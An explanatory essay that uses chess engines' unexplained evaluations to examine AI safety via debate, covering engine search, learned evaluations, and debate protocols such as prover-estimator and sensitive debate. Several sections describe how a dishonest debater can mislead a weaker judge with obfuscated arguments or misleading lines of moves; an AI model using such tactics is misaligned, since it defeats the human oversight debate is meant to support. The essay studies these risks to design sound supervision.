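# Chess engine evaluations as a test case for debating judgments that cannot be explained

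## What does a chess engine's evaluation say, and what does it leave out?

A chess engine is a computer program that analyses chess positions and chooses moves. It gives each position an evaluation, a number that shows which side stands better and by how much. The best engines play far better than any person, so players and researchers commonly treat the evaluation as definitive. The engine displays a number such as +0.80 and a line of moves, but it doesn't give reasons for preferring White's position, as a grandmaster could by pointing to a weak pawn or an exposed king.

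A general version of this problem arises in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. An AI system may come to judge scientific or medical questions better than the people who must decide whether to act on its answers, yet be no better than a chess engine at explaining them. Chess is a convenient small case because every position has a true value (a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play) and decades of games show how good the engines are.

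### Static evaluation and search

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon divided the choice of a chess move into two tasks, searching the tree of possible moves and evaluating positions (Ciancarini and Pareschi, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, 2026). Engines still work this way. A static evaluation is the engine's judgment of a position before it searches any moves. The crudest kind adds up the values of the pieces. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, a scale that *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces to the Modenese School of the 18th century. Engines report the result in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one pawn.

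Counting pieces is misleading when a capture is pending. If White's queen has just taken a pawn and Black can take the queen next move, White is a pawn ahead by the count but has a lost position. The engine corrects for this by searching several steps ahead through possible moves and replies. It takes static evaluations of the positions where it stops, then works backward from them, assuming that each side picks its best move.

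Suppose White is choosing between a queen capture and a quiet rook move, and positive numbers favour White. After the capture, Black has two replies, which lead to positions with static evaluations of +150 and −600. After the rook move, Black's two replies lead to +40 and +30. Black would answer the capture with the reply that leads to −600, so the capture is worth −600 to White. By the same reasoning, the rook move is worth +30. The engine plays the rook move and reports +30, along with the principal variation, which is the line of best play that leads to that evaluation.

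Real trees are much too large to search in full. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) puts the typical number of legal moves at about 35. At that rate, looking eight plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) gives more than two trillion lines. An engine searching 500 million positions a second would need about an hour and a quarter to look at them all, and two months for ten plies. Engines therefore skip as many lines as they can. In the example above, an engine that has already scored the rook move at +30 can abandon the queen capture once it finds the reply that leads to −600, because Black's other replies could only make the capture worse for White. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search, though engines also use riskier shortcuts that sometimes do.

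The two best-known engines balance search and evaluation differently. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain, relies on fast search and a small neural network. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second. Its network can keep up because a chess move alters only a few squares, and the program recalculates only the parts of the network that depend on them.

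Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, searches far fewer positions than Stockfish and uses far more computation on each. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its network's two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth searching. The value output predicts the result of the game. Each step of the search follows a path of moves to a new position, favouring moves that have a high policy probability or have led to good predicted results so far. The value of the new position then counts towards the evaluation of every move on the path. After many such steps, Leela plays the move that the search has visited most often. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela examined only 600 positions per move in the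 self-play games used to train one of its recent networks. It examines many more in tournaments, but still far fewer than Stockfish.

### From written rules to learned networks

Until 2020, people wrote Stockfish's static evaluation by hand. It was a weighted sum of terms for familiar chess concepts such as material, piece mobility and king safety, and programmers tuned the weights through huge numbers of test games. A user could have the program display a table of the terms and see where a score of +80 came from. This was a limited explanation, because the table showed how the terms produced the score but not whether the weights were right.

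In August 2020 the developers added a neural network, which Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* contrasts with the older method. The network starts from basic inputs, and its weights come from training on the evaluations of millions of positions that the engine had searched to a moderate depth. The gain in strength was large. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the version before it. (A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.)

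The readable evaluation stayed in the program for three more years, mostly idle, until the developers deleted it in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, which reproduces the note on the change, gives their reasons: the old code made up roughly a quarter of the program, no longer mattered for strength, and had not given them the ideas they had hoped for to improve the network. They still thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind ever written.

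Later versions have moved further from human concepts. The developers of Stockfish 19, the newest release, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Leela's value output learns from the results of games that Leela played against itself. No person supplied a reason for a score at any point in this process. Stockfish and Leela are also not independent, so when they agree about a position, part of the agreement may come from Stockfish's training on Leela's scores.

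Experiments can recover some of the information that an engine's evaluation leaves out. Tang and colleagues defined the value of a piece in a given position as the engine's evaluation with the piece on the board minus its evaluation with the piece removed, and trained a network to predict these differences. For a black bishop on the square g7, the network predicts about 450 centipawns in a position where White's pawns block the bishop's diagonal, and 950 in another where the bishop supports an attack. The beginner's scale gives 300 for both. The experiment shows how much the evaluation depends on the bishop, but a person still has to work out why.

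### What +100 means

Since a learned evaluation no longer counts pawns, its unit needs another meaning, and the natural choice is the chance of winning. Lichess, a free chess website, converts centipawns (cp) with a formula that Cui and colleagues also use:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × cp))

An evaluation of 0 gives 50%, +100 about 59%, +200 about 68%, +300 about 75% and +500 about 86%. An extra pawn's worth of advantage changes the odds so little because the curve describes games between people, who often lose an advantage.

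Stockfish's documentation now ties +1.00 to a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 to a near certainty of a draw. The winning chance is for games the engine plays against itself, according to Stockfish's *WDL model*, the project's notes on how it calibrates the scale. Nearly all the games it fails to win from +1.00 are draws, as a user points out in the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*. If a draw counts as half a win, +1.00 is worth an expected score of about 75% between engines, compared with 59% for the same evaluation between people on the Lichess curve.

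Leela reports separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. These can be combined into a single score by adding half the probability of a draw to the probability of a win, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) does in its work on a Leela network. Even this score leaves out how hard the position is to play. An advantage of +100 may rest on one narrow sequence of moves that few people would find, or on an extra pawn that any competent player could use. The evaluation also depends on how long the engine searched. Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish can give different evaluations of the same position when it runs on several processor cores.

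### How much of the skill is judgment at a glance

Elo ratings measure strength from game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. Tang and colleagues cite a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18, which came out in January 2026, and an estimate of 2747 for the first Stockfish. At those ratings, the first version should score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18. Stockfish 19 has since added up to 44 points in its developers' tests. These ratings come mostly from games between engines, so they don't measure exactly how far Stockfish is ahead of the best human players, but it beats any person even on old or cheap hardware.

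*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) tests how much of this strength comes from search. The researchers trained a network of 270 million parameters (adjustable numerical weights) to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. The network scored each legal move and played the one with the highest score, without exploring replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts the median grandmaster's blitz rating on the site at 2730.

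Miłosz and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. The same network rated only 2299 in a tournament among engines. Blitz also favors such networks, which need no thinking time, and nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, where a human opponent has hours to look for a refutation. For this reason, the paper avoids the word "grandmaster".

Searchless play has improved since then. Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer, a network of 191 million parameters that Leela now uses. On a scale that fixes the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' network at 2299, Chessformer rated 2374 when it played the move with the highest policy probability after a single pass through the network, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. The single-pass version used less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation. Combined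 with Leela's full search, the same design added over 100 points to the engine's strength, and the engine won three tournaments that included Stockfish.

Skill at solving tactical puzzles does not account for this strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of the network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points in play. Much of these networks' strength seems to come from judging positions where no forced win or loss is in sight. A short line of moves also offers the least support for those judgments.

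A Leela network does some calculation even when it judges a position "at a glance", in a single pass. Sandmann and colleagues, building on earlier work by Erik Jenner and others, found that the network internally represents future moves of the correct continuation, and that interfering with these representations changes its output. The user sees none of this calculation, only a probability for each move and a prediction of the result.

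### Disagreement without reasons

Human experts also judge at a glance. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite William Chase and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1973 that strong players rely on recognising patterns as well as on calculating. But a grandmaster can usually name the pattern, and another grandmaster can answer that it does not matter in that position. An engine's evaluation includes no named pattern to dispute, and Bhaskar and colleagues call engines "silent experts".

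Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview with Theo Wait, the director of operations at Lichess, that people can still disagree with an engine but can no longer argue with it. Cui and colleagues quote him as saying "we have lost the ability to explain why". A player may feel that a position is fine for Black while the engine shows +150. The engine's reply would refute any reason the player offered, but its output doesn't include a reason for the evaluation. In excerpts from an interview with Wait that Lichess published, Anand also said that a player who follows the engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is 60% of the way there, though probably without many of the details and finer points.

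Deferring to the engine works well in chess because the engine is rarely wrong. Deferring is harder when two strong systems disagree, or when a system has an incentive to mislead. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in such cases. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which to believe. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise the better argument, because each debater has a strong incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In a chess version, one engine might argue that White is winning and another that the position is level, with a club player as the judge.

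## Why do judgments without reasons cause trouble for debate?

The case for debate depends on the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the paper's version of debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements, a judge decides which said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each system only for winning.

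One example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the relevant considerations, because the debate follows a single path through them. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as one game of Go between strong programs is evidence about the first move.

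### What debate can decide in theory

To see which questions a weak judge could decide with the help of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, which roughly means that it stays practical as questions get longer. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can work out directly. If one AI system can show it evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. It can settle more questions if a second system can attack the evidence, and more still with each further round. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal debate decides every question in the class PSPACE.

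PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (again, one that grows polynomially with the length of the question), even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. It includes perfect play in any game with a suitable limit on its length, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink such a problem. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. The rules make her divide her count, so she says that 15 lie between 1 and 50 and 11 between 51 and 100. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, which really contains 10. Alice must then divide that half, and after at most seven divisions in total they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a count over all numbers of up to 100 digits, about 330 divisions are enough.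 *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that complex tasks may need very few human judgments.

In this example, Bob must know which half contains the false count, and for 100-digit numbers that could take far more computation than any real machine can perform. The PSPACE theorem allows this because it limits the judge's computation but not the debaters'. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

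### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the game by debating physics problems. The problems were too hard for the judges, who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers found a rule against most of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the system when it made the statement and let the opponent ask the copy what it had meant.

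Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step, as in logic or calculation, and generalising from data, as when a doctor recognises a disease from having seen many cases. Debate checks the steps of an argument, but the hope had been that it could also cover much of what a model learns from data. Even if the model hadn't reached its conclusion through explicit steps, there might be a long argument for the same conclusion in which a person could follow every step. The debaters would spell out only the disputed parts, so the judge would never need to see the rest.

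A chess engine's static evaluation relies mostly on knowledge learned from data, so any human-readable argument for it has to be constructed afterwards.

Human experts have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check. An expert can keep the argument short by using concepts they trust because those concepts have worked before. A layperson lacks both the concepts and the experience, so to persuade one, the expert must replace a single familiar idea with a long chain of elementary steps that the expert may never have thought through.

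In the discussion below the post, one contributor thought debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. The contributor's example was someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, which is hard to defend in a debate. A grandmaster's sense that a plan "never works in these structures" is similar. It may be excellent evidence about the position, but a judge who has not seen the same games can't tell it from a bluff.

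### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If honest debaters have to give long arguments that differ from their real reasons, dishonest debaters can give long arguments too. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal error that neither side can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that there must be a flaw somewhere, but the honest debater can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

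They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Together these two claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) The debater can split each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time, to get four claims, one of which is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

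If an argument is a tree of 1,000 sub-claims and one is false, a judge who has time to check 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. In the other 98% of cases, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as with an honest argument. A 50% chance of finding the flaw would take 500 checks. But if the conclusion could fail only when at least 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 random checks would expose a false conclusion about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it fails only when many steps do.

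One illustration of the problem uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. RSA encryption relies on such numbers being hard to factor. Nobody has published a factorisation of RSA-2048, though much smaller numbers of the same kind have been factored recently. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, describes how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude in September to adapt existing software and factor RSA-896, which took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, writes that RSA-2048 remains out of reach of ordinary computers. In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken it. The Straits Times reported on 30 November, in *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim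 and that no AI company had confirmed it.

The debate is over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and gets the result that RSA-2048 is composite. The debater then defends the test with a two-step proof, first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

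The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues in two steps, first that there is no prime factor below X, then that there is none above it. The debater chooses X so that the error seems equally likely to be in either step. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which side of X the smaller factor was on could keep narrowing the range, and would factor the number under debate after about a thousand answers.

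So the honest debater can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the proof of the primality test. If the judge asks for more detail, both arguments expand into many small claims. All of these claims are correct except the dishonest argument's claim about the tiny range that contains a factor. A judge can reliably tell the two arguments apart only by checking enough steps to be sure that the honest one has no errors.

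Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in the primality proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. If so, the failure to find an error would support the proof but not the dishonest argument. Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an argument of this kind, indistinguishable from an honest one, for every question they studied. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two partly expanded examples, each with around 30 claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

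This changes what the theory can guarantee. The researchers had hoped that debate, with the right to question copies of a debater, could handle even more than PSPACE. They then argued that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much more modest class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. In this class, Merlin, an untrusted prover, supports a "yes" answer with one written proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks the proof in polynomial time and may make random choices. Debaters who can verify no more than this could write out their whole arguments for someone to check, so debate adds little.

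### Protocols that avoid the hidden flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras accepted this limit in 2024 with a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. The debaters write out a complete argument in steps that a person can judge. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can then always win, and the judge may need to check only one step. But the debaters still have to produce the full argument, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare to making a programmer document how and why every piece of a large program works before anyone has asked about it.

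Their newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids the full write-up by changing who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues inside it. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, but she earns it only if she gets the direction right. The protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's new estimates with his previous ones, except in the last round, when it compares his estimates with a human judgment.

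Suppose Alice reaches 1,000 sub-claims through three rounds of ten, and neither debater can find the false one. In the first round, Bob gives each of the ten sub-claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't identify the flawed one either, so she probably picks a sound one, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. In the next round he spreads that 10% over ten smaller claims, at 1% each, and in the last round the figure falls to 0.1%. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can produce good enough estimates with computation comparable to Alice's. The computation required rises exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so each round must have only a few.

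The new rule creates a difficulty for an honest Alice, because Bob can attack a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts. To guarantee that she can win, her argument must be stable. Suppose someone alters the answers to the sub-claims at random, in any combination, so that each answer has a probability of at most ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means that small errors in the evidence do little damage. (An earlier preprint used a different definition, which led to an error in its main theorem.)

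If 400 of 600 studies support a drug, about 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it. A random set of 100 errors among the 400 always overturns the claim and includes each favourable study with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4. In the tree of 1,000 sub-claims, every sub-claim must be true, so a single random error always overturns the conclusion. Each sub-claim has only a 1/1,000 chance of being the one affected, so ρ is 1,000.

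If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim, even when it is true and both debaters know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because their protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. They suggest that debaters might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, which often depend on every step, and reserve debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

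*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice states which of her sub-claims are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. This repeats until a person judges the last one. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. A three-level argument with 99 sub-claims at every step has about 970,000 claims at the bottom, but if ρ is at most 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average.

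Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to use human judgment is to ask people questions and record their answers. For the 1,000 sub-claims, their bound implies that a checker with 20 human judgments can be at most two percentage points more likely to accept the conclusion when it is true than in some case where it is false. Random sampling gives the same 2%. To be right 90% of the time in both cases, the checker would need at least 800 judgments.

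### Whether a bare intuition can pass

These papers don't discuss bare intuitions, but their conditions make it fairly clear that debate would handle one poorly. Alice must be able to break her claim into parts, answer each part correctly, and end with questions that a person can judge. An engine that outputs only +150 provides no parts, so the stability condition has nothing to apply to and the judge has to assess the position unaided.

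An argument for the engine's evaluation could be built out of moves, but it would be fragile. Proving that White wins after a certain move requires showing that every Black reply fails. With 35 legal replies, one overlooked defence overturns the claim, so ρ is 35. Three such levels give about 43,000, compared with 64 for three levels of the drug-study kind. A stable argument would have to combine many separate signs that White is better, none of them decisive. People would have to be able to check each sign, and both sides would have to agree on a rule for combining them. The engine's evaluation doesn't provide the signs or the rule.

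Chess also fits the theory badly at the last step, where a human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human judgments as defining what is correct. That may suit a question about what people want, but the true value of a chess position doesn't depend on what a club player thinks of it.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question the assumption in most of this work that an AI system's advantage over people is computing power. They think the advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't, which is the kind of knowledge that troubled Barnes and Christiano. In their model, the debaters start out ignorant and learn from the judge's verdicts, and wrong verdicts can do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary online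 learning. There, k wrong labels eventually lead a good learner to make little more than k mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which a learner with a perfect judge would make at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d can be arbitrarily large. They also found cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a limited number of mistakes.

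Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or for grounds to trust what a model has learned from data without defending each judgment in a debate. Lines of chess moves are an obvious candidate for the restricted kind of argument, since an engine can always give one to support its evaluation.

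## What can a line of moves prove to a weaker judge?

A club player can follow an engine's line of moves on a board, and an opponent can question any move in it, so the line looks like the kind of argument that debate needs. How much the line proves depends on how the search produced it and how much of the search the judge would have to see.

### From the tree to the line

In the small tree below, White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and White has two moves after each reply. The engine stops there and statically evaluates each of the eight final positions. The numbers in brackets are the values it calculates from those evaluations.

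```
White to move (+70)
├─ Knight move (+70)
│  ├─ Black castles (+70): White can reach +70 or +20
│  └─ Black trades queens (+110): White can reach +110 or −40
└─ Pawn capture (+10)
   ├─ Black retreats (+300): White can reach +300 or +180
   └─ Black recaptures (+10): White can reach +10 or −90
```

The engine works backward from the ends of the lines. After the knight move, castling leads to +70 and trading queens to +110, so Black will castle, and the knight move is worth +70 to White. After the pawn capture, Black will recapture, and White can then reach only +10. This procedure is called minimax because White always chooses the maximum score and Black the minimum. The principal variation is the knight move, castling, and then the move that leads to +70.

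The evaluation at the top of the tree is a copy of the static evaluation at the end of the principal variation. The search picked that position from the eight but did not explain its evaluation. Björnsson and Marsland, in *Multi-Cut αβ-Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, note that programs treat these evaluations as if they were the results of finished games, although they are usually only estimates that help to rank positions. A judge who asks why White is better and is shown the line still has to ask why White is better three plies later. The line helps if White is a rook ahead by then. If the new position is as obscure as the old one, the judge has learned which moves the engine predicts for both sides, but not why the resulting position favours White.

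The line also omits positions that the evaluation depends on. Suppose the engine should have scored the position after Black recaptures at +90 instead of +10. White's best move would then be the pawn capture, and both the engine's evaluation and its line would be wrong. A judge who checked every position on the line would not discover this.

### How much of the tree a proof needs

Suppose the judge trusts the static evaluations and only wants to check that the search combined them correctly. To show that White can get at least +70, the judge needs only the knight move, both of Black's replies, and one good White answer to each. That takes two final positions, +70 and +110. To show that White can't get more than +70, the judge needs one good Black reply to each of White's first moves, and then all of White's follow-ups. That takes four final positions, +70, +20, +10 and −90. Since +70 is in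 both groups, five positions are enough. The other three could have any values without changing the evaluation.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the general rule in 1975. As Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, presents it, a tree with W moves at every turn and a depth of D plies has W^D final positions, and the smallest part of it that establishes the value has

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

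final positions. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For the small tree, W is 2 and D is 3, which gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5.

With 35 moves per turn and ten plies, the full tree has about 2.8 × 10^15 final positions. The smallest tree that proves the value has 105,043,749, or about 10^8. The principal variation is ten moves long. An engine that searches 500 million positions a second could check the smallest tree in about a fifth of a second, but a person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than three years.

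The formula somewhat overestimates the size of the tree in real chess, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured the effect with a tournament chess program and found that merging such positions cut the smallest tree to about a quarter of its size at nine plies. The merged tree is still far too large for a person to check.

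An engine may not have a complete proof to give the judge. Björnsson and Marsland's paper describes one of the riskier shortcuts that programs use to skip lines. Where the program expects a player to have a strong reply, it tries several candidates with a shallower search. If enough of them look good, it assumes that at least one would also look good in a full search, and skips that search. The time saved usually improves play, but the program has then only assumed that some of the replies needed for a complete proof exist.

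### Which claims are cheap to check

Proving that a move is bad has the same structure as proving that a move wins. To prove that a move by White wins, White needs an answer to every reply, then an answer to every reply after that, and so on. A refutation can prove that White's move is bad with a single good reply by Black and the follow-up it needs. But to show that the reply is good, Black has to be able to meet everything that White tries next.

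Over the next five plies, a proof that White's move wins must cover every Black reply at three turns, or about 43,000 lines. A proof that White's move is bad can choose a single reply for Black each time and must cover every White move at only two turns, which gives 1,225 lines. That is far fewer, but still too many for a beginner to check.

Refutations are short in practice because most of them are forcing. A player in check often has only one or two legal moves, and after a capture the judge can ignore most replies that don't win the piece back. Berliner (1974) gives an extreme example in *Chess as Problem Solving*, from a game a former world champion played while facing 20 opponents at once. White sacrifices the queen and forces checkmate nine moves later, a sequence of 19 plies. Programs of the time typically searched about five plies and had no chance of finding it. Berliner thought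 that nearly all masters would find it, because the main line has few branches. If Black had two options at each of the nine turns before mate, there would be 512 lines to check, compared with about 79 trillion if Black had 35 options at each turn.

A second advantage of a forced mate is that every line ends in checkmate, which the judge can confirm from the rules without static evaluation. A line that ends with one side a rook ahead is nearly as good, since a beginner can count pieces and knows that an extra rook usually wins.

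Plaat and colleagues make a similar comparison to explain why some searches take less computation than others. Suppose two moves are each good enough to refute the opponent's last move. One starts a series of checks that wins a queen, while the other leads through quiet moves to a small positional advantage. The checks need a smaller tree because they leave the opponent fewer legal replies. The large gain also makes it easier to show that the move is good enough, whereas a small advantage leaves little room for error.

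Having several refutations also makes a claim more robust. Björnsson and Marsland point out that if a player has only one good reply and the program misjudges it, the error can spread to the top of the tree. If there are several good replies, another can take its place. In the terms of prover-estimator debate, this part of the argument is more stable, though the opponent's turns have no such protection.

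### Two claims about one position

The Elephant Trap, a well-known opening trap, shows how short a convincing refutation can be. It arises after 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.Bg5 Nbd7 5.cxd5 exd5. Black's knight on f6 stands between White's bishop and Black's queen, so moving it seems to lose the queen. White therefore appears to win a pawn by taking on d5 with the knight.

The refutation is to take White's knight on d5 with the f6 knight anyway and let White's bishop capture the queen. Black's bishop then gives check from b4, and White's only legal move is to block with the queen on d2. The bishop takes the queen with check, White's king recaptures, and Black's king takes the bishop that captured Black's queen. Both queens are gone, and Black has won a knight for a pawn.

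A beginner can check all of this. The refutation takes seven plies, and White's only real choice is whether to take the queen. No other move at that point captures anything or gives check, so if White declines, White has lost a knight for a pawn and the bishop is still under attack. The final position also needs little judgment, because Black is two points ahead on the beginner's scale. A judge who misjudged the rest of the position by a whole pawn would still reach the right verdict.

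Suppose White plays the quiet pawn move 6.e3 instead, and an engine gives White +30. When asked why, the engine shows the line 6.e3 Be7 7.Bd3 O-O 8.Qc2 c6 9.Nf3 Re8 10.O-O Nf8. In these ten plies, both sides develop their pieces and castle, and neither captures anything. Material is level, and the static evaluation of the final position is again +30. If the judge asks what happens when Black plays the bishop to d6 or b4 instead, the engine gives another sensible line that ends with level material and White slightly better.

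A strong player could add that White often advances the b-pawn to b5 to weaken Black's pawns, while Black looks for play on the other side of the board. But this plan takes many moves, Black can interfere with it, and it doesn't appear in the engine's line. The margin is also small, so a judge who misjudges the final position by a third of a pawn can get the wrong answer.

Press and Golubev (2026) drew the same distinction when choosing positions for *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They left out forced mates, because the mating line is already an explanation, and overwhelming advantages, because the explanation is often trivial. They kept positions where the best move was worth between +75 and +125 centipawns to the side making it, roughly a 57–61% chance of winning on the Lichess curve, and compared that move with one at least 75 centipawns worse.

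Even in these cases, they collected 12 quiet positions from several plausible continuations of each move rather than relying on the engine's main line, because a move's benefit may appear only several moves later. In one of their examples, a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4, where Stockfish would have pushed one to c4. A line beginning with c4 would have shown Anand what to play, but not necessarily why.

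### Weak replies from a dishonest debater

Because a line includes moves for both sides, a dishonest debater can make a bad move look good by choosing poor replies for the opponent. In the small tree, the debater could recommend the pawn capture, show Black retreating, and finish at +300. Every move is legal and the final static evaluation is correct, but the line is misleading because Black would not retreat.

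The Elephant Trap allows a more natural version. The debater says that taking on d5 wins a pawn because Black's knight is pinned, and gives a line in which Black replies by moving a bishop to e7. White's knight then takes the knight on f6, Black recaptures, and White is a pawn ahead. The bishop move looks sensible because it shields the queen. A beginner who knows the rules but not the trap has no obvious reason to object.

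The remedy is to let the other debater choose the replies. In the tree, that debater replaces the retreat with the recapture, and White can no longer get more than +10. In the trap, the debater has Black's knight take on d5. The defender of the claim may then answer with any move, and the two continue as in a game. The judge follows one path of perhaps ten moves instead of checking 10^8 positions. Irving and colleagues hoped for this reduction in work when they compared a debate to a single game between strong programs.

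A single line of moves proves less than the full tree of possible moves would. It shows that this challenger didn't find a better reply, which is good evidence only if the challenger is strong and wants to win, rather than secretly cooperating with the other debater. If the claim is that White is slightly better, even perfect play by both sides leads to another position whose evaluation the judge can't check.

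In tic-tac-toe, a plan can work against one opening and fail against another. Cui and colleagues describe a second player who wins if possible, otherwise blocks any threat, and otherwise takes the centre, a corner or a side, in that order of preference. This plan is enough to draw against an opponent who starts in the centre. But an opponent can win by starting in a corner and then, after the second player takes the centre, taking the opposite corner. The second player takes a third corner, which creates a threat. The opponent blocks it by taking the last corner and now threatens two lines at once.

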